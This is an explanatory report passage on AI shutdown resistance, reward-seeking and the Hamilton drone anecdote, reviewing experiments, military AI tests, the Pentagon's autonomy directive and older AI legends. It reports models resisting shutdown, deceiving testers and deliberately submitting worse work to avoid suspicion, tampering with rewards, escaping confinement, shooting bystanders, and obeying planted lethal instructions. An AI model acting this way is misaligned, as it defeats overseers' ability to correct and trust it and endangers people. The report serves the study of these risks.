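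Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, each resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when the researchers did not mention shutdown in the instructions. When the user's message asked the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers specified that the request applied even if the task was unfinished, but in only 2% when they added that the request took priority over "literally any other instruction".

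The highest rate of shutdown resistance in the study is 97%, in runs with an explicit instruction not to interfere. This figure probably comes from runs that placed the instruction in the system prompt, where an application's developer sets its general rules. Schlatter and colleagues found, to their surprise, that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction there than in the user's message. Other combinations of model, instruction and placement gave a rate of zero on the same maths problems, so readers need to know all three to interpret the 97% figure.

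Thorstad gives several reasons not to treat these results as evidence that future AI systems will resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic. The models were solving maths problems, so nobody would have been harmed if they had kept working. The study used a single task, and Thorstad attributes the resistance largely to Grok 4. That last reason holds only for runs in which the researchers asked the models to allow a shutdown. Without that request, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

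### Survival or unclear instructions

Thorstad's other reason for caution comes from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which argues that the models were told to solve all the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from doing so, without being told clearly enough which mattered more. The company's interpretability team rebuilt the test for its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and varied the instructions, running each version 1,000 times.

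| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

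The 7% is less serious than it looks because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference. The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

A result of zero still leaves room for a small risk. If a model resists with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no resistance in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about

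$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and 500 clean runs with 0.6%. Google DeepMind accepts that more runs might turn up some resistance, and that it might return in a modified version of the test.

In December 2025, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a replication done as a one-week project. It used Palisade's code and o4-mini, with 100 runs for each set of instructions. With Palisade's instructions, the model resisted in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. The 95% interval for the new figure is 8% to 22%, so the replication confirms the behaviour but leaves its rate uncertain. With Google DeepMind's wording, the model resisted in none of the runs, which by the formula above is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

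Palisade's researchers replied that they mostly agreed. They said they had never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and they too thought that a drive to complete the task explained much of the resistance. But some models still resisted under Palisade's own versions of the priority instruction. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well. Palisade's researchers added that a determined search will find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one is little evidence of how a model acts under ordinary instructions.

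Palisade's researchers acknowledge that the same argument applies to a prompt that produces bad behaviour. A result found on the second attempt means more than one found on the thousandth, and they report finding theirs on about the second. Few accounts of alarming AI behaviour include the number of attempts, and Hamilton's did not.

In 2025 Palisade told models that they would never run again after being shut down, and resistance rose substantially in every model in that comparison. Google DeepMind threatened to wipe and replace its models, but none resisted. The two results are compatible if such a threat matters only when the instructions leave it unclear what takes priority. Palisade suspected that its models had recognised the threat as fiction.

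Readers of Google DeepMind's post disagreed about what the clarified instructions had shown. One thought the models could still have worked out that a shutdown would interfere with their goals, but given more weight to an explicit order. On this view, developers can suppress each unwanted strategy they think of by adding a sentence to the prompt, but they will not think of every strategy. The person who replied distinguished between a model that avoids one shutdown because it would end one task and one that tries to preserve itself in general. The maths test fits the narrower explanation, and the replier no longer regarded it as evidence for the broader one.

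Google DeepMind's narrower explanation is enough to account for Hamilton's drone. A drone could kill its operator without any wish to survive, simply because the operator was stopping it from destroying missile sites. This explanation makes the story sound less like a rebellion, but it doesn't make the behaviour less likely. The drone's mission to destroy missile sites conflicts with the requirement to obey vetoes, just as the maths problems conflicted with the shutdown. Google DeepMind describes its results as evidence of accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

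Imitation could explain some resistance unrelated to a task. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more when they knew other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying patterns in human writing about protecting loved ones or strangers.

### Orders from an uncertain source

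Newer models obey stop requests much more reliably, provided they can check who is asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents working on programming and other computer tasks, inserted a stop request partway through, and asked a model to continue from there. They tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six wordings of the request inserted at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could confirm that the request came from their operator by verifying a digital signature.

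The models failed to comply with stop requests in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% for recorded sessions with real software developers. Before adding the signature, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller version in which the request arrived as plain text. They had also hidden false stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working; the correct response was to ignore these.

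| Model | Kept working, signature available | Kept working, no signature | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

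All the figures in this table are for Terminal-Bench 2. When requests were unsigned, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were mostly also the easiest to fool. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests and all but one of the false ones, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all of the genuine ones and most of the false ones. A military drone would face the same problem, since an enemy who can imitate the operator's radio could order it back. Disobeying some unverified orders is therefore a sensible precaution, and the rate of non-compliance alone does not distinguish this caution from defiance.

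Verification did not stop all disobedience. In the recorded developer sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. The most common reason models gave in those sessions was that the task came first. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown, then asked to postpone it because the model had not yet submitted a finished repair. After another request, which included a warning that its computing budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

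These models mostly ignored an order, whereas Hamilton's drone killed the person who gave it. In 77% of the non-compliant responses in the tests without a signature, the model simply continued the task. This report does not count that as operator interference, because the model did nothing to prevent the operator from stopping it by other means. In the earlier worked example, a drone that can fire despite a veto gains nothing by killing its operator. An agent that can keep working after a stop request has just as little reason to interfere with whoever sent it.

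An AI that never resisted its operators would still be dangerous if other people could impersonate them. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes simulated agents that ran a crew's life support. When the researchers planted instructions to shut down the life support, some agents complied, and in 35 episodes the entire crew died. Newer models resisted the instructions better, but unevenly. GPT-6 almost never began a shutdown, while Grok 4.7 carried out the lethal shutdown in every trial where the instruction appeared to come from a trusted source. The source's apparent authority affected compliance far more than whether the request would kill anyone.

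### Robots with and without guns

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research moved its shutdown test onto a physical machine. A language model controlled a robot dog, saw through its camera and had the task of patrolling a room. The room contained a large red button that would shut the dog down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, doing so in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

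The physical robot dog's rate of three out of ten is compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%. That range includes the simulated result, so the lower physical rate does not show that models behave better in the real world. In simulation, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The physical trials are the closest experiment to Hamilton's story in one respect, because a machine on patrol overrode a decision by a person in the same room, but it had no weapon and did not attack the person.

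*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes an experiment from 30 November 2026 in which five models controlled a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. The robot's only task was to deliver a package, and at every step the model received an image from the robot's camera. In one scene, an aggressive protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs.

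The people killed in these simulations were bystanders, not operators. The protester was an obstacle to the robot's goal, as Hamilton's operator was, but had no authority to veto the delivery or switch off the robot. Shooting the man who was beating a worker did not help the delivery and may have been an attempt to protect the worker. The experiment shows that some models will use lethal force without being asked to, but it does not show whether they would use it against a supervisor.

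Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. If they also had 30 runs in each scene, their true rate could still be up to about 10% per scene, but the difference from 21 out of 30 is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.6 is not generally disobedient. GPT-5.6-Sol, from the same generation, almost never ignored a stop request in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. A model can follow its operator's orders and still shoot a stranger, so developers have to test for the two separately.

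A model that behaves safely and honestly in written scenarios may not do so when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe and honest in the written versions. When controlling the robot, however, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

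Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't show how often models would fail in real homes. They found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, which is an innocent explanation for the knife incident but not for the denials. False reports make it harder for people to correct a machine, even if nobody is harmed. The knife incident is also a reason to check, when an AI is said to have attacked a person in a simulation, whether the system recognised what was in front of it.

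### Models that work for the grader

All these models went through reinforcement learning before the tests, in which a grader, usually another program, scores the model's answers. They may therefore have carried something like the drone's pursuit of points into their new tasks. As with the drone, watching a model do ordinary tasks cannot show whether it pursues the score itself or only has habits that score well.

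In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents about its makers. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that a model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A model whose behaviour does not depend on the grader's preferences should act much the same after either set of documents, or side with the leadership.

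They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise in 40% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and in 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap due to the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The trend also appeared in an average over 14 coding tests, though its strength varied between tests.

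Deliberately training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Apollo Research compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to hack its rewards. When the documents changed the grader's supposed preferences, the original model's behaviour shifted by 33 percentage points and the reward hacker's by 86. This suggests that a model that learns to cheat on some tests also becomes more attentive to graders on others. In the drone example, the drone would go from habitually attacking one operator to looking for anything that blocks its points, including a relay aircraft it has never seen before.

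Anthropic trained a large model on many of its own training tasks that had exploitable flaws. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that the company considers the result "a plausible proxy" for what might happen if it made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its confined environment and attacked other computer systems to steal an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, which is close to operator interference because developers correct a model through its reward. But the model's targets were computers, and Anthropic normally tries to avoid this kind of training.

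A model that learns reward hacking, such as cheating on programming tests, will not necessarily act against its operators. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to hack their rewards without misbehaving severely in other ways. It also mentions an attempt by the UK's AI Security Institute to reproduce earlier Anthropic findings with open models. The institute found consistent reward hacking but less consistent misbehaviour of other kinds.

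Variety in the training may explain part of the difference. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a strategy of thinking about reward can win even if it is very rare at the start, because it works in every kind of task, while a specialised habit works in only one. The rarer the strategy is at first, the more varied the training has to be for it to win. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor. This is a mathematical argument, so it supports the trend in o3 but does not confirm the cause.

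Some of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Apollo Research cites two from Anthropic. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. The card for Claude Mythos describes a model that accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Misleading the people who check a model's work interferes with oversight and achieves some of what Hamilton's drone achieved by force, since an operator can hardly veto an action that the system has disguised.

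### When a model suspects a test

A language model can also work out that its situation is artificial, which the agents in the gridworlds could not do. Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify its own written reasoning from the runs in which it did not immediately comply, and people checked a sample of the results. In 33% of these runs, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Among the smaller group of failures after an explicit instruction to comply, the figure was 89%. Some apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle.

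A model that suspects it is being tested can also look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models did more to preserve themselves when their written reasoning stated that the situation was real. Apollo Research describes models that sided with the user over the grader because they identified the choice as a test. Apollo used training to give models its invented beliefs partly to avoid this problem, because a capable model may treat a preference stated in the instructions as a trap.

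It can be hard to tell what a model has concluded about its situation. OpenAI found that by the end of a model's capabilities training, its reasoning about tests and graders had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to answer simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was being evaluated. A model may also recognise a test but misjudge its purpose, for example by wrongly concluding that testers reward obedience when they are checking whether it refuses dangerous instructions.

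Test designers can make their scenarios look less like tests. Biyani and colleagues asked outside judges to guess whether their shutdown scenarios were evaluations, and the judges recognised scenarios built from real developers' conversations much less often than those built from standard benchmarks. Scenarios with guns, affairs and dying executives are much harder to disguise, so the most dramatic experiments are limited evidence of how models behave outside them.

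Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that models which had refused to pick out targets in drone and satellite images usually complied once testers told them it was a game.

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

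The testers had asked the models to attack computers, so the models had not turned against them. But the models went beyond the systems they were permitted to attack, which is evidence against the idea that behaviour in a simulation stays there. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has a configuration error and cannot be solved within the permitted systems.

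## What published military tests show

The US military has used reinforcement learning to train software for aircraft since at least 2019, and some of the results are public. No AI attacked its operator in the best-documented tests. Most of these tests would have given it no incentive to, because the simulator contained no operator or the operator had no veto that the AI could remove.

### Winning head-on

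DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials from September 2019 to August 2020. In this contest, eight teams built programs that flew a simulated F-16 in close combat against a single opponent. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. They work at the Johns Hopkins laboratory where Ashcraft and colleagues later trained an agent to kill a shopkeeper.

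The laboratory combined a freely available flight model with its own software, so that fights ran much faster than real time. It also supplied practice opponents. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. Another used scripted responses to different states of the fight. The best was an agent trained by fighting earlier copies of itself.

On the last day, which DARPA broadcast live, a program by the small company Heron Systems won the final and then beat a human pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign "Banger", was a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. The program scored most of its kills at the merge, when the two aircraft first meet, and Banger got past that point only in the fifth fight.

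The scoring rule helps to explain these tactics. Lockheed Martin's team, which came second, set it out in a paper by Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the aircraft's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

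$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

which is 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. The direction of the attack does not appear in the formula, so a head-on pass counted as much as an attack from behind. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or flew below 1,000 feet, and Pope and colleagues mention no penalty for risking a collision.

Human pilots usually try to get behind an opponent, and US training rules forbid them to practise head-on gun attacks because the aircraft might collide. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft go from 3,000 to 500 feet apart in about 1.4 seconds. A person can hardly aim in that time, but the programs could adjust their controls 50 times a second and always had the opponent's exact position. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, using aggressive shots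 from the front and side.

Whether this was specification gaming depends on what the designers wanted. DARPA wanted to know whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, and a program that wins at the first pass avoids most of them. But a pilot in a real war might take the same shot, and Lockheed's engineers knew that their reward allowed it. The programs resembled Hamilton's drone only in that the scoring shaped their tactics. Nobody in the simulation could veto a shot, so the programs had no supervisor to get around.

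### Repairing the reward

DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping rewards tend to encourage behaviour that is "unintended or not in the spirit of the game". They preferred to start their agents on easier versions of the task. Lockheed's team used shaping rewards because an untrained agent might never get an opponent into its cone.

The program built by Pope and colleagues consisted of three separately trained flying policies and a fourth policy, the selector, which chose among them ten times a second. Their paper gives the formula for every part of the reward, including several terms meant to prevent unwanted behavior.

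| What earned reward | Unwanted behaviour | Remedy | Did the team report seeing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing the nose at the opponent from any side | Head-on attacks | None for the two "shooter" policies; the third policy earned reward for getting behind the opponent | Yes |
| Closing in from behind | Overshooting and ending up in front | Less reward at short range, and later a penalty for getting too close | Yes, once, in a fight after both remedies were in place |
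| For the selector, getting into a firing position | Switching between policies in a way that takes the aircraft too low | A penalty that starts at about 1,400 feet | No, only as something to prevent |

The remedy for overshooting reduces the reward for a fast approach as the program nears its opponent. A program closing from directly behind at 500 feet per second receives almost 1 point per step when it is far away, 0.5 at 2,900 feet and about 0.02 at 900 feet, so continuing to rush in brings little reward.

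The engineers gave the selector an altitude penalty because they feared that switching between the three flying policies could crash the aircraft, even though each policy had already learned to avoid the ground. Their results don't show that the penalty helped. A version without it lost 3 of 300 test fights by flying too low. Of two later versions with the penalty, one lost none this way and the other also lost 3.

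Pope and colleagues also describe one overshoot, in a fight that their program went on to win, but both remedies for overshooting were already in place by then. They explain the purpose of the overshooting and altitude terms in the reward, but do not say whether an agent had misbehaved before they added them. In Hamilton's story, by contrast, the trainers introduced a penalty after they saw the drone kill the operator. Papers on air combat may leave out many cases in which misbehavior led to a new penalty, since engineers usually describe the reward that worked and not every version that failed.

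The Lockheed team also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, by about one part in a million. Over thousands of steps, these differences sometimes turned a loss into a win. The team fixed this by cutting off the later decimals of the program's inputs and outputs. Without such a fix, a saved copy of Hamilton's drone could attack its operator on one computer but not on another. A single rerun would therefore prove little, and an investigator would need to measure how often the drone attacked over many runs.

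### With a pilot on board

AlphaDogfight was preparation for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, which moved from simulators to small drones and then to a full-sized aircraft, the X-62A. The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force rebuilt so that experimental software could fly it. DARPA announced in *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) that in September 2023 AI had flown the X-62A in close combat against an F-16 with a human pilot.

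The two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*. Test pilots on board the X-62A could switch off the AI but did not need to during the dogfights. The aircraft also has a safety system that disconnects the experimental software if it exceeds preset limits, much like the second computer that Steve Wright described to the BBC.

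These protections limit what the flights can show about operator interference. An AI that controls only the flight path can't remove the pilot's switch, and nobody has reported that its reward depended on whether the pilot used the switch. A crash would have killed the pilot but also ended the AI's flight. On 2 May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the aircraft while AI controlled it. Johns Hopkins APL reports that the team had been running preparatory tests since April.

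VENOM, the F-16 project at Eglin that Hamilton was involved in, also keeps a pilot in the cockpit who can start and stop the software. Its first aircraft arrived for conversion in April 2024, so it had no converted F-16s when Hamilton spoke in May 2023. Its engineers could already have been using simulators, however.

The Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, have no pilot on board to flip a switch. General Atomics' version first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October. By early 2026 the Air Force was fitting them with mission software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. The Air Force lists Shield AI, which bought the AlphaDogfight winner Heron Systems in 2021, among the companies that worked on the X-62A. Air Force officials have said that a human will decide when a wingman uses lethal force, which sounds like an approval rule. Under such a rule,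 as in the worked example, a drone gains nothing by silencing its operator.

### A radar without an override

The published test closest to Hamilton's story is the U-2 flight of December 2020. Its AI, ARTUµ, had learned in simulation to search for missile launchers and earned points for finding targets. The pilot could not overrule it. The U.S. Air Force press release *AI Copilot* gives the date of the flight as 15 December, while Kahn gives it as 14 December.

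The pilot watched for enemy planes while ARTUµ searched for launchers on the ground. Both tasks required the same radar, and ARTUµ allocated it between them. The software had trained on more than half a million simulated runs, and in the test its opponent was another computer program.

The press release describes the flight as teamwork and does not mention the missing override. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, disclosed it in *Popular Mechanics*, writing that ARTUµ made the final calls "with no pilot override". A spokesman told the *Washington Post* that the designers had deliberately left the override out "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". Kahn quotes both. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the explanation disingenuous and pointed out that the reconnaissance helped select targets for a missile strike.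 Roper thought fully autonomous aircraft would have to wait because an enemy could still trick the AI too easily.

ARTUµ had no reason to act against the pilot, because the pilot could not override its control of the radar. It also had no means of attacking the pilot. The Air Force had adapted it from MuZero, a game-playing program that Thornley cites as unable to act against the people who run it.

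ARTUµ's reward also gave it a reason to keep the pilot alive, because it lost points if the enemy shot down the U-2. How well this protected the pilot depended on the numbers, which Kahn's report does not include. Suppose a launcher is worth 10 points. Suppose also that using the radar to hunt instead of to watch for threats finds one more launcher on average, but raises the chance of being shot down by 5 percentage points. If losing the aircraft costs L points, hunting scores higher whenever

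$$10 > 0.05L$$

which means whenever L is below 200. With a penalty of 100 points, the AI would take the radar and expose the pilot to the extra danger. A badly chosen reward could therefore put a person at risk without any attack, in a machine that really flew.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), four months before Hamilton's talk. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. A drone that selects and attacks targets unless an operator vetoes the strike therefore counts as autonomous, while one that strikes only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous.

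Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The directive does not define "appropriate", and according to the Arms Control Association, neither did the original 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

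The directive's testing rules come close to describing Hamilton's scenario. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions and against an adaptive enemy, and the tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". An attack on the operator would be an "unintended engagement", the directive's term for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Developers must keep the probability and consequences of such failures to an acceptable level. The directive lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, which would cover the loss of the communications tower in Hamilton's scenario.

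Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the department to report such waivers.

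This is the review that Shanahan said would have caught a drone like Hamilton's. It comes late under the definitions at the back of the directive. Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Air Force researchers could have trained a drone to hunt missile sites, watched it kill a simulated operator and changed the reward without having to tell any of the three officials. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, so it would not apply to a U-2 with ARTUµ on board.

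On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader definition, under which the software that selects targets would itself count as a weapon. The 2023 version of the directive applied to Hamilton's colleagues when he gave his talk.

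### Why outsiders see little

The directive requires developers to test their weapons but not to publish the results. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked which weapons had gone through the review, a Pentagon spokesperson replied that the department could not comment on "any particular weapon system". Some of the policy is also secret, as the June 2026 memorandum provides for a classified annex (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

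The simplest reason for not publishing test results is that they are classified. According to a Pentagon memo described in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying records cause "dysfunction" in the department. Some test results may therefore stay secret only because nobody has reviewed them.

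Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but at least four of the act's nine exemptions could apply to a simulation like Hamilton's.

| Exemption | What the law lets an agency withhold | What it could cover here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national defence information | Tactics against enemy missile sites |
| 3 | Information that another law protects, such as military technical data under export control | The simulator, the reward function and the trained policy, even if unclassified |
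| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government | A contractor's training methods |
| 5 | Internal memos that a court could not order the agency to hand over in a lawsuit | Staff discussions about what went wrong |

The live broadcast of the AlphaDogfight final drew more than 440,000 views on YouTube, but the public can't see the organisers' full report to DARPA. The report is unclassified, but the organisers marked it "For Official Use Only". That label is not an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act, so officials who refused to release the report would have to cite one of the act's exemptions.

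The act also covers only an agency's own records and those a contractor stores for it. If a company trained a drone at its own expense and never delivered the logs to the government, the act would not cover them. This matters because private companies do much of the work. The X-62A programme alone had five industrial partners. The Air Force also would not say who had won the programme's dogfights.

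Laws that require reports of AI incidents don't fill the gap in the published record. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Lockheed's team trained each of its flying policies for up to a month. If they used a single machine with eight graphics processors, as their description suggests, each policy took at most about 3 × 10²¹ calculations, roughly 1/30,000 of the California threshold. The California law also defines most reportable incidents by real harm, such as death or injury, which an attack on a simulated operator doesn't cause.

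A US Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the rules would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Congress may therefore soon learn more about this testing than the public does. Whether a simulated attack would count as an incident depends on the final wording.

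The lack of a public record is much stronger evidence about real flights than about simulations. A drone that killed its operator on a test range would leave a body, witnesses and an accident investigation, and the Air Force normally publishes a report on its most serious accidents. The absence of any such report is good evidence that this has not happened. A simulated killing leaves only a log file that nobody has to release, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that none took place. It isn't evidence of a cover-up either, since there would also be no report if, as the Air Force maintains, nobody ever ran the simulation.

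## Earlier anecdotes and the life of a corrected story

No log file from Hamilton's test is available, so the nearest comparison is with similar older stories whose origins someone has traced. Three are often repeated. In one, an army's neural network detected the weather instead of tanks, which probably never happened. In another, kangaroos in an Australian flight simulator fired missiles at a helicopter, which did happen, but in a less dramatic form. In the third, a program called Eurisko won a war-game tournament with a fleet no human would have built. That happened much as its programmer first described it, though he later remembered it differently.

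### The network that saw the weather

In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network sorts every test photograph correctly and then fails on a new set. Someone notices that the photographer took all the photographs with tanks on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise clouds.

Gwern Branwen, who also programmed Armstrong's camera puzzle, looked for the source of the tank story on and off for more than five years. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions. The oldest in print dates from 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research, called it a "legend" in an article. Hubert Dreyfus also told it in a book that year, without the word "legend". A similar account had appeared in a television documentary in November 1991, and one person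 remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

Almost every detail changes from one version to the next. The tanks appear on sunny days in the Dreyfus article and on cloudy days in a 2008 version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. In a textbook version, the network detects the angle of the shadows, because the army had its tanks out in the morning and the photographer photographed the empty range after lunch. A 2002 university lecture put the network inside unmanned tanks in the Gulf War, where it did nothing on bright days and fired wildly on hazy ones. Tellers who gave a source usually cited another recent teller, often Dreyfus, and those citations led no further back.

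The tank story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that it came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Afterwards he stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, but did not report that anyone had checked.

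Branwen suspects that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a small network at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963 to find tanks in aerial photographs. Branwen's introduction states flatly that they had constructed their data to avoid the flaw in the story, but the evidence further down, though good, is less conclusive. A 1962 report from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, and the photographs seem to have been taken from low altitude under similar light. Branwen doubts that the network could have learned overall brightness. No document shows that Kanal or Randall was at Fredkin's talk, so the match rests on the subject and the approximate date.

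If Branwen is right, military secrecy helped the rumour. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, so the people best placed to answer Fredkin could not publish their results. As people repeated Fredkin's suspicion, they began to present it as a finding and added an account of its discovery, with a failed demonstration, a suspicious Pentagon and a sceptic who wanted one more test. The drone story changed in a similar way within days, when people turned the phrase "one simulated test saw" into a claim that Hamilton had seen the test himself.

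An image classifier can fail in the way the tank story describes. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, once had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the program learned to identify the classes by the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich discovered this from a map of the image regions that the program relied on. His case is not evidence that a tank detector actually failed this way.

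An entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, does not prove that an event happened. The database has an entry called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", and one of the reports filed under it is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which argues that the incident never took place.

### Kangaroos with missiles

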